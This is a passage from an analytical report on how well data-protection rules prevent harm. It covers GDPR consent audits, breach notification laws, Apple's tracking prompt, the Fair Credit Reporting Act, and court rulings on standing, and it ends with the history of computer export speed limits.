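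Websites give much less attention to duties that apply after a user consents. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but *Breaking the illusion* (2025), an audit of web forms, reports that 90 percent of the forms gave no information on how to withdraw. Pre-ticked boxes, which anyone can see and courts have ruled on, appeared in only 1.4 percent.

### Privacy officers and their files

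A company can also meet a duty by producing documents. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Waldman drew on interviews with people who work on privacy and product design at technology companies. Waldman argued that much of the companies' compliance consists of policies, training sessions, impact assessments and audit trails. These show that a process took place, while the products go on collecting about as much data as before.

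The idea comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Employers set up policies and grievance procedures, and judges gradually began to accept the procedures as signs of fair treatment without looking hard at whether they worked. Waldman feared that regulators and courts would come to treat complete privacy paperwork the same way.

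Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more favourable in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom people in the field regarded as leaders. These officers described their work as protecting customers' trust and expectations, which went well beyond what any statute required and involved them in decisions about new products. The officers credited pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, whose power to act against unfair or deceptive conduct is so broad that companies could not be sure what would break the law. They also credited the spread of state laws that made companies tell people when their data had leaked. For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the interviews to four European countries and found this kind of officer mainly in Germany and the United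 States.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leaders, so they describe compliance near its best, while Waldman studied what happened to the law's aims by the time they reached engineers. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed named a vague standard as a reason for taking care. A broad ban on unfairness, unlike a checklist, gives a company no clear point at which it has done enough. But both accounts rest on interviews with insiders, and neither traces what happened to the people whose data the companies held.

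Consent platforms are the clearest example of compliance sold as a product. According to Nouwens and colleagues, their makers tell websites that installing a consent box will make them compliant, although the law appears to prohibit much of the tracking behind it. Critics have accused regulators of a similar mistake, focusing on the design of consent boxes when they could be examining the tracking.

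### Fewer apps, less stored data

Economists have found that the GDPR led to large changes in how firms handle data, which suggests that compliance was more than paperwork. Lawmakers wanted some of these changes.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. After the GDPR, EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to the US firms, about what one would expect from a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Much of this reduction is what the GDPR asks for, since it tells organisations to collect only the data they need and to delete what they no longer need. Deleting data also removes the risk that it will leak from the firm. But the records measure only how much data firms stored, so they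 can't show whether the firms got rid of dangerous files or useful ones.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, it estimates the long-run loss to users at about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

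Some of those apps may have been careless with data, in which case driving them out was a success. Others may have been harmless apps whose makers didn't want the legal work, and their departures were false alarms. A count of departures doesn't show how many apps were of each kind, and the policy conclusion depends almost entirely on that.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 popular websites used software from outside vendors for advertising, measurement and similar jobs. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites tended to drop the smaller vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. The fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, except among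 advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

With fewer vendors, fewer companies have a copy of each visitor's data, which is a gain for privacy. But the firms that already knew the most about people were hurt least, so the larger share for Google and Facebook is a setback for anyone who sees data protection as a limit on power.

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied who uses the right to refuse tracking, with data from a company that works for online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers but could follow the rest for longer, probably because many who opted out had already been deleting their cookies to protect their privacy. Someone who deletes cookies every few days appears to an advertiser as a series of new visitors who never return, which makes the data less reliable.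 With these people gone, the remaining consumers were easier to predict and advertisers valued them more, which made up for some of the lost revenue.

The right to refuse therefore helped careful people more than those who had never thought about privacy. The latter may even have become somewhat easier to target because the careful people opted out.

### Breach notices and identity theft

None of this research measured harm to people. The best-known attempt to do so concerns US state laws that require firms to tell people when their personal information has been lost or stolen. States began passing these laws in the early 2000s, and 45 had one by the end of 2009. Lawmakers hoped that people who received a letter would watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and that firms would improve their security to avoid having to send letters.

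State breach notification laws have a narrower trigger than the GDPR. They usually define personal information as a name together with something like a driving licence or credit card number. The duty to notify is tied to an event, and begins only when an outsider gets hold of that information. At least 25 states require notice whenever this seems to have happened. Others require it only if harm to consumers is reasonably likely, which ties the rule more closely to the harm.

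*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) relies on the fact that states adopted these laws at different times. It uses identity theft complaints that victims sent to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and compares how they changed in states that had just adopted a law with how they changed elsewhere. This controls for lasting differences between states and for shocks that hit the whole country at once. Breach counts wouldn't have worked as the measure, because the laws force firms to report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number appears to jump when a law passes.

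"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that the laws cut identity theft due to breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The article's highest figure for the share of known identity thefts that come from corporate breaches is 35 percent. At that share, the laws would prevent about 21 of every 1,000 identity thefts.

The estimate changed between drafts. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that the version Romanosky and colleagues presented in 2008, with data to 2007, found a fall of 2 percent. A later draft found a fall of 5.7 percent. Adding two years of data and several more states could well explain the rise, but an effect this small is hard to measure from complaints, because many victims never file one.

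The laws also cannot affect most identity theft. Some thieves steal letters or search through rubbish. Romanosky and colleagues cite a telephone survey in which 12 percent of identity thefts came from dealings with a firm and 56 percent of victims did not know the cause. Among US Secret Service cases with a known source, about a quarter began with a firm.

Critics had predicted that breach notification laws would do little. Fred Cate, a law professor, argued that a letter is too weak a remedy if breaches cause harm and a needless cost if they don't. People who get too many letters may also stop reading them.

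Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, doubted that breach notification laws make firms protect data for fear of losing customers. In 2014 thieves took 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement shops. If customers punish careless firms, Home Depot should have lost more trade where a rival was close by. The researchers compared 20 weeks of debit card sales at 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with sales at 114 stores that did not. They found no sign of a loss.

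That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect on sales is near zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for customer visits is more precise but still allows for a fall of about 5 percent. The design could not detect a loss that hit all the stores equally. It also does not test whether a letter helps the person who receives it, which may be how the laws reduced identity theft, if they did.

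State breach notification laws also differ in who must be told about a breach, who can sue and how likely harm must be before notice is required. An article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* criticizes scholars for treating the laws as if they all did the same thing. An average effect across 45 laws could hide a few that work well and many that do nothing.

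### Apple's tracking limits and fraud

The strongest evidence that limits on data can reduce harm comes from a company's rule. On 26 April 2021 Apple began requiring every iPhone app to ask permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies combine data about one person from different apps. Apple withholds the identifier unless the user agrees. By March 2022 only 17 percent of users had agreed.

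*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025) examined whether fraud fell as a result. Co-author Devesh Raval works at the FTC. Apple's rule did not affect Android phones, so it should have mattered more where more people had iPhones. The researchers used location data to estimate the iPhone share in each US zip code, and matched it with complaints from January 2019 to June 2022 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that handles complaints about banks and lenders.

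Complaints in areas with many and few iPhones moved in parallel before the change and diverged afterwards. Within the same county, a zip code whose iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher had 6.1 percent fewer complaints than it would otherwise have had. The fall was concentrated in kinds of fraud that need personal data, such as account takeover, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. Dark web prices for stolen financial data and data from phones rose, as one would expect if supply had shrunk.

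The paper also covers the reverse case, in which Congress in 2017 cancelled rules that would have made internet providers get consent before sharing customers' browsing history. Fraud complaints then rose in areas whose providers collected the most data. The rules had never taken effect, so cancelling them only assured providers that no such rules were coming, and it is a little surprising that this alone would raise fraud so soon.

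The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate shrank by up to half, but kept its direction, when the researchers controlled for differences in income, education, age and employment between areas. Bian and colleagues reported in a June 2023 draft that complaints fell by about 3 percent if 10 percent more people refused tracking, and the comparable figure is now around 7 percent. The drop is also much smaller in the FTC's wider collection of fraud reports, at 1.1 percent for 10 points more iPhone share. The paper uses that figure to estimate a saving of roughly $274 million a year, a little under 5 percent of the $6 billion in losses that people reported in 2021. Complaints are an imperfect measure of fraud, although correcting for neighbourhoods where victims seldom complain made the estimate slightly larger.

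Apple's rule is an artifact rule because it applies to any app that requests the identifier, whether a bank's or a fraudster's, regardless of how it will be used. It still seems to have reduced harm, which counts against the view that such rules always drift. Like the cookie rule, it makes companies ask first, but every app must use the same prompt, access is denied until the user agrees, and an app may not ask again after a refusal. Apple also controls the identifier, so a refusal takes effect without the app's cooperation, whereas a person who clicks reject on a website depends on the website to comply.

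Article 88b of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let people state their choice once through a technical signal, for instance from the browser. Dimova and colleagues welcome this provision. An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites were free to ignore it.

### Which failures the evidence supports

The first section listed five ways a proxy can fail: misses, false alarms, avoidance, ageing and paperwork. The evidence on data rules is very uneven across them.

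Avoidance is the best documented effect. Hiding the reject button on a second screen is a clear example, and websites found new methods as regulators ruled out the old ones. When guidance and court rulings established that silence and pre-ticked boxes were not consent, some companies began to claim a "legitimate interest" in tracking, a legal ground that needs no consent. Others ask visitors to either accept tracking or pay. In 2025 this was still rare, at 0.24 percent of consent boxes overall and 2.3 percent in Germany, but Meta had tried it across its platforms. More websites now require visitors to log in, which lets them collect the data themselves.

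Data protection duties also produced paperwork. The unread lists of 315 companies and the forms with no way to withdraw show organisations seeking consent in form but not in substance. Waldman's account suggests that the same happens inside companies, though its evidence is harder to check.

False alarms are probably common, but nobody has a good count of them. The obvious candidates are the apps that left Google's store and the breach letters sent in states that require notice even when harm is unlikely. As the section on personal data explained, a duty can also serve a person's rights even when no damage was likely, and then the cost is not wasted.

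Harms that a rule misses are hard to study because the rule leaves no records of them. The surveys of identity theft are a rare exception, since they count stolen post as well as stolen databases. The cookie rule has fewer gaps than its nickname suggests. It covers any storing or reading of information on a device, including fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its settings without leaving a file behind. This broad wording has aged quite well, but the assumption that people can decide sensibly about hundreds of companies on every site they visit has aged much worse.

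### Why so few studies measure harm

The GDPR took effect across the EU on one day, so researchers have no untouched group there to compare. They have used American firms or visitors from outside Europe instead, but many global companies changed their practices everywhere. The breach laws arrived state by state and Apple's rule reached only some phones, and these are the two cases where researchers could estimate an effect on fraud or identity theft. American researchers also had a long-running official collection of complaints to use. Much of the harm that data protection is meant to prevent, such as unfair job rejections or a chilling effect on protest, produces no complaints to count.

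The consent audits are a direct test for people who see data protection as a matter of rights, because a person who cannot find the reject button has lost the choice the law promised. On that view, the law has done badly for a reason that has little to do with how it defines personal data. The audits are only indirect evidence for people who want the law to prevent harm, since a regulator can count the websites with a reject button, and raise that number with fines, without learning whether anyone is safer.

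*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of studies of the GDPR, notes that research on manipulative consent boxes led to no reform of the GDPR itself. The research had some influence on a newer EU law, the Digital Services Act, which restricts interfaces designed to mislead people.

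## Proposals to regulate uses and harms of data, and the objections

If officials can't tell from the kind of data whether it will hurt anyone, they could instead look at what people do with it. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued for this in *Data Is What Data Does*, published in final form in January 2024. American lawmakers and regulators had already tried versions of the idea on credit reports and telemarketing, which gives us some experience to judge it by.

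### Solove's argument from inference

Solove sees no coherent theory behind the lists of sensitive data in privacy laws and thinks many of the categories are too vague to use. The larger problem is that companies can often infer sensitive facts from data that isn't on the lists, as the grocery shop did with its pregnancy scores.

Language models have made such inference easy. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a Reddit post and asked where the writer lived. The writer had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection on the way to work. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

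Lawmakers then have two poor options. If the law also protects data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022, nearly all personal data become sensitive, and Solove thinks most organisations are already breaking the law on a vast scale. If the law ignores inference, a company that may not ask about pregnancy can infer it from shopping data.

Solove concluded that regulators can learn nothing useful from the data alone. A home address is harmless on a parcel but may be deadly if a violent former partner gets it. The data scientist Ellie Graeden made the same point about medical records in The Hill's *A smarter way to prevent the misuse of personal data*. Putting the records on billboards violates the patient's privacy, but sharing them responsibly with the people treating the patient does no harm.

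Solove therefore wants protection in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. Under such a law, a grocer that used its receipts to plan its stock would have light duties. A grocer that sold pregnancy scores to employers, endangering the job prospects of the 125 customers it had flagged, would have heavy duties or face a ban.

Solove's conclusion about the data alone goes a little far, since a file of HIV test results is more dangerous on average than a file of shoe sizes. Beales and Muris, two former FTC officials, share Solove's interest in consequences, but their *Choice or Consequences* (2008) treats the sensitivity of stolen data as critical. A thief can use a social security number to open accounts in someone else's name, but can do almost nothing with just a name and address.

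Inference narrows that gap but doesn't close it, because guesses take work and are sometimes wrong. Solove makes a strong case against letting a list of data types decide what an organisation must do, but a weaker one against using such a list as a screen.

### Fifty years of credit reports

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, the same year as the Hesse act, but made coverage depend on how information is used. The US act covers "consumer reports", roughly any information about a person's finances, character or way of life that someone uses, or expects to use, in deciding whether that person gets credit, insurance or a job. A list of past addresses falls under the act if a company sells it to landlords who are screening tenants, but generally not if the company sells it to people looking for old school friends.

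The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets credit bureaus, the companies that collect records of how people pay their debts, supply reports only for certain purposes, including lending, insurance, employment and transactions the consumer started. It also regulates the files themselves. Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate, show people their files, investigate disputes and leave out most bad debts after seven years.

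A lender who turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the credit bureau. The applicant has a reason to read this notice, since an error in the report may be why they were turned down, whereas a cookie banner appears before anything has happened.

Beales and Muris argued that credit reporting works only because people cannot opt out. If borrowers could keep missed payments out of their files, those with the worst records would do so, and lenders could no longer tell a defaulter from someone who had never borrowed, so a law based on consent would have ruined the system. They linked the growth of credit reporting to the spread of credit, noting that the share of families in the poorest fifth with a credit card rose from 2 percent in 1970 to 38 percent in 2001.

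They also report that outstanding consumer credit grew from $556 billion in 1970, in constant dollars, to $7 trillion in 2002. The two totals come from different sources, and the second almost certainly includes mortgages. Consumer credit without mortgages was around $2 trillion in 2002, so real growth was closer to fourfold than twelvefold. Neither figure separates the effect of the act from the effects of cheaper computers or a richer population.

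The Berkeley law professor Hoofnagle (2013), in *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, judged the same record much more harshly. He pointed out that credit bureaus were already doing "big data" in the 1960s, so anyone who wants to regulate uses can look at the bureaus' history. Future of Privacy Forum's *Talking Big Data with Professor Chris Hoofnagle* quotes his verdict: "systemic unaccountability", errors that cost people money, and "business externalities passed off as crimes". The last phrase fits identity theft, in which a lender opens an account for an impostor without checking properly and the person impersonated has to clear up the mess.

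The evidence on errors supports Hoofnagle. In a study that the FTC published in February 2013, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with the researchers' help. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and about a fifth got a bureau to change something. Corrections moved 5 percent of participants into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The same share of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be 10 million people.

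Some errors are unavoidable because names and numbers are unreliable. A bureau that requires exact matches leaves genuine records out of a person's file, while one that accepts loose matches adds strangers' debts to it. But the bureau's paying customers are lenders, and a person harmed by a false match can't move their file to a rival bureau.

The list of purposes works only if the buyer tells the truth and the seller checks. ChoicePoint, a data broker, sold records on about 163,000 people to identity thieves posing as businesses. According to the FTC's *A Proposed Framework for Businesses and Policymakers* (2010), the company paid a $10 million penalty for alleged violations of the act and $5 million to compensate consumers.

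Nobody knows what would have happened without the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Before 1970 people had no federal right to see their files, which could include gossip about their drinking or marriages, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with later ones. The act let people see their files and limited who could buy them, and the industry kept growing, but the act did much less to make the credit bureaus careful.

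### Regulating the phone call

Until 2001 the FTC mostly asked websites to tell people what data they collected and offer a choice about its use. In 2000 a majority of its commissioners asked Congress to make this compulsory, and also to require sites to give people access to their data and keep it secure, but Congress declined. Timothy Muris became chairman in 2001, with Howard Beales running the consumer protection bureau, and moved the agency towards preventing three kinds of harm: physical harm such as stalking, economic harm such as identity theft, and unwanted intrusions into daily life.

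Telemarketing was the strongest example for this approach. Most people had chosen to publish their phone numbers, and a machine can dial at random without information about anyone, so giving people control over their personal data would not have stopped the calls. The FTC regulated the calls instead. From 2003, people could add their numbers to the Do Not Call Registry, and most telemarketers were barred from calling them. The registry held more than 140 million numbers by 2008 and over 200 million by 2010.

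Beales and Muris attributed the success to how little effort the choice required. People had to make it only once every five years, could easily change their minds, and knew exactly what they were refusing. By contrast, someone who agrees to share data can seldom get it back after learning what happened to it.

The registry has become much less effective, however. It worked against companies that regulators could find and that feared fines. Internet calling later let fraudsters, often abroad, make huge numbers of calls from false numbers for almost nothing, and by 2017 the FTC was receiving about 7 million complaints a year about unwanted calls.

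### Whether to leave collection alone

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and executives who advised President Obama, took the argument further in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014). The report recommends that policy focus mainly on whether particular uses of information harm people's privacy, and less on collection.

The advisers gave technical reasons. An official can't know what to forbid at the moment of collection, because a private fact may emerge only when someone combines two harmless-looking data sets or runs an algorithm invented after the data were collected. Sensors also collect more than their purpose requires. A home alarm that responds to gestures, for example, may contain an ordinary phone camera, which records everything in the room.

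PCAST proposed that data carry tamper-proof tags specifying what others may do with them, that systems log every use for auditors, and that violators face penalties. People would choose a privacy profile from an organisation they trusted, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports, instead of reading privacy policies. The organisation would check apps on their behalf. In 2014, the users of tagged data were mostly intelligence agencies and large companies, but PCAST thought such systems could spread more widely within five years if there was enough demand.

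The working group included Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive. It cited an article by Mundie in support of controlling the use of data rather than its collection. Companies with large stores of data would gain from such a policy, though that doesn't make the technical argument wrong. In a comment to the Commerce Department, Bedoya and Vladeck, of Georgetown's law school, criticised the White House's reports on big data for treating collection as inevitable regardless of what consumers wanted.

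The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the position "big data exceptionalism". *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017) disputes that society must give up limits on collection to get the benefits of data science. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) summarises one of her arguments, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit defines domination by how far one person is able to interfere in another's affairs, so a servant with a kind master is still unfree because the master could turn cruel. On this view, a company with a detailed file on someone has power over them even if it never uses the file.

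Supporters of use rules can reasonably reply that Pettit objects to power its holder can exercise at will, and that an effective law on uses would take that discretion away. But a use rule limits a company's power over people only if auditors can see what the company does with its files and courts punish abuse. The credit bureaus' record suggests that enforcement will be patchy.

A company that obeys a use rule can still lose the data or have to hand them over. *Why Collection Matters* (Brookman and Hans, 2013) argued that consumers have a legitimate interest in collection itself, because stored data can be stolen, misused by employees or demanded by the government, and because people behave differently when they think someone is recording them. A use rule for the company doesn't bind thieves, and a later government can change the rule while the company still holds the data.

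PCAST's own findings strengthen this objection. The advisers told policymakers to assume that data, once created, are permanent, because nobody can be sure that every copy has been destroyed. If deletion is unreliable, the only sure way to keep a dangerous file from existing is not to collect the data.

Collection limits are also more practical than PCAST feared. Apple's tracking prompt is one, and it seems to have reduced fraud. But PCAST's technical argument is much stronger for street cameras, because nobody controls what they record the way Apple controls the identifier that apps ask for.

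Hoofnagle also worried about who would write the rules on use. As O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* explains, Congress itself limited what companies may do with credit reports and genetic data, whereas many newer proposals would let companies decide which uses are acceptable and what counts as harm. Hoofnagle expected companies in that position to collect everything they could. In a comment to the Commerce Department, Hoofnagle also noted that many industry-sponsored studies that favour use rules leave out the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

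These objections are stronger against PCAST than against Solove, whose test covers the risks of collecting and transferring data as well as using it. A regulator applying his test could forbid a company to build a file that was too dangerous to keep, but would have to judge the danger before anyone had used the file.

### Which harms count

Any rule about harm needs some idea of what harm is. In 2010 the FTC's staff conceded that counting only physical injury, financial loss and intrusion was too narrow. People can also be harmed by damage to their reputation, by the fear of being monitored, or by learning that a company shared their health information without asking. Angel (2026) interprets the agency's later consultation on "commercial surveillance" as a shift in focus from the usual privacy harms, and from notice and consent, towards the distribution of power in the data economy.

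Scholars spent much of the twentieth century looking for one definition of privacy, such as secrecy or control over information about oneself. In *What is Privacy?* (2021), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argued that this was a mistake because any single definition leaves out some real problems and lets companies look responsible while they cause them. If privacy means control, a company can offer pages of settings and still design its product to manipulate people. Facial recognition may damage a whole community even if each member has agreed to it.

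Hartzog credits this view to Solove, who regards privacy as a family of related problems without a common core. Both therefore think lawmakers should start from particular problems. Hartzog also notes an objection by Ryan Calo, another privacy scholar, that Solove's approach has no limiting principle, or test for what falls outside the family. This may be a minor defect for a theorist, but a company needs such a test to know whether its plan is lawful.

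*Privacy Harms* (2022), by Danielle Citron and Solove, lists physical, economic, reputational, psychological and discrimination harms, harms to relationships, and harms to autonomy, which include manipulation and losing control of one's data. Almost any unauthorised processing takes some control away from somebody. If that loss alone counts as harm, a harm rule covers nearly as much as the personal data rules that Solove wants to improve on. If it doesn't, the rule fails to protect the people who most mind companies holding files on them.

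### What happens when courts ask for proof

American courts have gone furthest in demanding proof of harm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers sue over wilful violations and collect between $100 and $1,000 each without proving a loss. Thomas Robins sued under it because Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people, described him as an affluent married man with children, a job and a graduate degree. Robins was out of work and said all of this was wrong.

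In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) the Supreme Court held that a violation of the act does not always give a plaintiff standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury, and Congress can't create one merely by giving people a right to sue. The justices doubted, for instance, that a wrong postcode in a file could hurt anyone. They sent the case back, and in 2017 an appeals court decided that errors like those about Robins were concrete enough for him to sue.

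*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) set a stricter limit. TransUnion, one of the three large credit bureaus, sold a service that checked customers' names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report showed a possible match. The case grew to cover 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged the same way over seven months.

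TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of these people to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that they had standing. The files of the other 6,332 contained the same false alert, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone in that period. The court held, by five votes to four, that these people had suffered no concrete injury. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send the reports later could not support a claim for damages, because that never happened.

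The jury had awarded each person $984 in statutory damages, on top of a larger punitive award. Without the 6,332 people, statutory damages fall from about $8.1 million to $1.8 million, though TransUnion had been equally careless with every file. Congress had imposed a duty to keep files accurate, but the justices in effect turned it into a rule about harm for private lawsuits in federal court.

One argument for the majority's view is that, without a limit, lawyers can gather thousands of people who never noticed a violation and demand sums unrelated to any damage. Another is that public agencies can still enforce the duty on everyone's behalf. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, thought it obvious that a false link to terrorism harms people, and pointed out that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to an accurate file.

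Citron and Solove think courts look for the wrong kind of injury. Privacy violations often do a little damage to each of many people, or damage that appears years later, so a judge who looks at one plaintiff at a time sees almost no harm. The two propose that courts require proof of harm when a suit is meant to compensate a victim, but not when it is meant to deter a company.

The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in May 2023. Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies from social and demographic information so that parties could target their advertising. One man was upset to learn that the postal service had linked him to a party he wanted nothing to do with. He claimed €1,000 in compensation, although the prediction had not been passed to anyone else.

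The EU's Court of Justice held that people can get compensation for a GDPR violation only if they show that it caused them damage, but that distress does not have to reach a certain level of seriousness to count. In December 2023 it added that a person's well-founded fear that criminals may misuse their data after a hack can be damage. Some of the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case might therefore have won compensation under EU law if they could show that the alert had distressed them.

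Compensation on these terms may be small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate. Few people will go to court alone for €100, so the sum could deter a company only if very many users claimed it together.

### Judging a risk in advance

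Solove's test covers risk as well as harm, so a regulator could apply it before anyone was harmed. But someone would have to estimate the risk of a use in advance, and past incidents are a poor guide. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at the 24 largest data breaches reported between January 2000 and June 2005 and found evidence of fraud after four of them. The others may have been harmless, or the fraud may have been impossible to trace.

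The FTC's 2013 case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, shows how far informed people can disagree. An employee had installed file-sharing software on an office computer, and by 2008 outsiders could download a file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 patients. The FTC may act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

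An administrative judge at the agency dismissed the case in 2015 because, after several years, nobody had shown that any patient had suffered, and the judge thought harm was possible but not likely. In 2016 the commissioners reversed the decision on the same facts, finding that exposing medical details was itself an injury and that the danger of misuse had been significant. A federal appeals court threw out their order in 2018 because it required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing.

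Congress avoided such disputes over credit reports by deciding once, for everybody, which uses were acceptable. That works for common, well-understood uses, but a list can't cover uses nobody has thought of yet. As Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would predict, deciding each new use separately is expensive because the same questions arise millions of times. Companies could estimate the risks themselves at less public expense, but they benefit from finding the risks low, and Waldman's interviews suggest that much of what they produced would be mere paperwork.

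Solove's test therefore needs a public regulator with access to companies' records and enough technical skill to question their estimates. The regulator also needs the power to forbid a use because harm is probable, in terms exact enough for a court to uphold. Private lawsuits in American federal courts can't replace this regulator, because since *TransUnion* those courts will not award damages for a risk of harm that never materialized.

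## Performance limits on exported computers and chips

American export officials already do much of what Solove's test would ask of a regulator. Before a sensitive sale, they judge whether the buyer is likely to do harm with the goods. They can't examine every exported computer, so for decades they have used computing speed to decide which sales to review. Exporting a computer above a set speed requires a licence from the Commerce Department, while exporting a slower one usually doesn't.

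Export limits in the 1990s were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design, chiefly the clock rate of its processors, rather than by timing it on a real task. The limit in 1992 was 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006).

From January 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and those in much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central Europe needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few other states were effectively banned. Tier 3 comprised China, Russia, India, Israel and 46 other countries. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

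Exporters had to decide which kind of buyer they had, which was hard in China, where many state companies have close ties to the army. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit office was then called, reviewed the new system in *Export Controls* (1998). The number of licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Seventeen computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

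### Why speed stood in for weapons work

Engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, so a country doesn't need a supercomputer to build a bomb. Fast computers matter more for later, smaller and more efficient designs. They let a country simulate explosions instead of setting them off, which hides its progress from foreign observers. But the simulations rely on data from real tests, and few countries have that data.

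An Energy Department study, which the GAO summarised, concluded in June 1998 that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan had tested weapons the month before, and could now make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia would gain less because it had so much test experience. A new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers were good enough.

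A computer's speed indicated danger only when considered with the buyer's test data, which no customs officer could measure. The same computer could greatly help one laboratory and be nearly useless to another, much as the coded comments in the Banco Popular case were personal data for the Board but perhaps not for Deloitte.

### Five increases in six years

The president raised the Tier 3 limit five times between 1996 and 2002.

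| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The final figure is nearly a thousand times the limit of 1992. Ordinary computers were quickly catching up with the limits. According to the Arms Control Association, desktop computers with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in Beijing would have required a licence under the 1996 limit.

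Officials mostly set each limit according to what would soon be on sale. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because the industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 increase also followed an industry forecast that 32-processor servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be sold in large numbers within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten manufacturers named in the president's report was making such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the department's military computing needs.

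This made the limit nearly useless as a sign of military value. Licensing was also lenient. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China.

### Clusters and the missing analysis

The limits applied to single machines, but by 2000 engineers could link many small ones into clusters that exceeded them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. An Indian computing centre on the American list of buyers suspected of weapons work was advertising its own cluster design. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned in a February 2000 analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

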